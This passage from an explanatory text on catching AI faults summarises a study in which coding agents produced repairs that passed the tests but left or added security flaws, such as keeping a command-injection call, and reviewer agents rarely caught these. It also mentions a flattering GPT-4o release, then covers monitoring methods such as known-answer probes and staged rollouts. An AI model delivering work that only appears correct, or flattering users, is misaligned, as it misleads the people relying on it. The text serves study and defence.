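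In an experiment, researchers can count all the attempts. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for silent failures, defined as code repairs that pass the available tests but leave or create a security flaw. They gave 150 Python programming tasks to seven agent frameworks, which are programs that let a language model plan and carry out work in steps. All seven used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old, and they produced 1,030 usable attempts.

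A security scanner and a scoring formula flagged 252 of the repairs that had passed the tests. The researchers examined these by hand and confirmed 170 as silent failures, of which they rated 22 as critical. They sorted the failures into three categories:

| Category | What the agent did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Left out a necessary protection | 82 | 48.2% |
| Introduction | Added a flaw that was not there before | 52 | 30.6% |
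| Inadequacy | Added a protection that an attacker could get around | 36 | 21.2% |

In one case of omission, an agent was asked to repair code that built a system command from a user's input, which would let an attacker insert commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The repair passed because the tests used only harmless inputs.

The 170 failures are 16.5 per cent of all attempts. The share is at least that high among attempts that passed the tests, because the total also includes any that failed them. The figure can't be used as a general rate, because Bai and colleagues chose some tasks to find more examples of patterns they had already seen, and their scanner may have missed other flaws. They also studied only security, and none of the systems was in use.

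Some of the frameworks assign one agent to review another's work. Bai and colleagues report that these reviewers rarely flagged the flaw in the confirmed cases. However, the confirmed cases exclude any flaw that a reviewer noticed and the agents then removed, so the finding doesn't show what share of flaws reviewers catch. For the same reason, incident reports don't show how many faults a developer fixed before release.

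Different frameworks often failed in the same way. Of the 170 failures, 107 came from 26 tasks on which at least three frameworks left or created the same type of flaw. All seven frameworks used the same model and received nearly the same instructions, so a second framework used to check the first might often have made the same mistake.

### Watching a system in service

Some faults will get through testing, so developers also need ways to find them after release, such as continuing to send the system questions with known answers. If the operator of the irradiated classifier had inserted a picture of a dog after every ten ordinary pictures, the fault would have been visible within about ten pictures. Finding a fault that affects only some requests may take many questions. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong server, there is a 91 per cent chance that at least one of 300 test questions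 will go there (1 − 0.992^300 ≈ 0.91).

That one question may still get a good answer, as questions put to Claude often did. Known-answer tests work best when a fault-free system always gives exactly the same output, as Ma and colleagues' healthy machines did. These tests also cover only the questions someone chose.

Comparing machines needs no answer key, so it works on any input. Anthropic's engineers showed that the code behind the compiler fault gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on Google's specialised AI chips. OpenAI found its weaker hardware by running the same evaluations on each type. Doing every calculation twice would double the cost, but engineers can check a matrix multiplication, the main operation in a neural network, much more cheaply. Take

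[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 50],

where a semicolon separates the rows. The columns of the first matrix add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying (4, 6) by the second matrix gives (62, 72), which must equal the column sums of the answer, and 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. If the processor had computed 51 instead of 50, the second sum would be 73 and the check would fail. For two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the full calculation takes a billion multiplications and the check about a million.

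This is a consistency check like those for language models, applied to arithmetic. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) says that detection by such methods adds almost no overhead. The check can miss errors that cancel each other out, and it can't reveal a fault in the weights. The flattering version of GPT-4o had a fault of that kind, so it would have flattered people on every machine.

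User reports can reveal faults that no developer thought to test for, and were important in uncovering the flattery and Anthropic's faults. But they are slow and hard to interpret. Better records help. Tibo describes a feedback command that let OpenAI's engineers trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had produced the answer. Users can also collect evidence themselves. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of her Claude Code session files and found that the tool had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account did not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms closely matched.

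Gradual release limits the damage while the developer gathers evidence. In the opinion article *Your ML model passed every test*, Pandey (2026) recommends starting with a shadow mode, in which the new system processes real inputs but its answers have no effect. The developer would then give it a small share of real work and withdraw it automatically if results get worse. He also recommends practising the withdrawal, because he has seen an "instant" one take 40 minutes and require three approvals.

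How quickly a gradual release reveals a fault depends on traffic. Suppose users normally complain about 1 per cent of answers, and a fault raises this to 1.2 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a developer needs about 43,000 answers from each version. A popular chatbot could collect these within hours. The invoice company, with 10,000 invoices a month, would need more than eight months. The developer also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI's trial with a small group of users failed to reveal the fault because the faulty version scored well on the measures used.

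The invoice company would probably discover the misread apostrophe only through a complaint. Its known-answer tests contain no Swiss invoices, and every machine running the network would output the same €500. The supplier in Zürich is likely to ask for the other €12,000, but if the company had overpaid, it might never have heard about the error.
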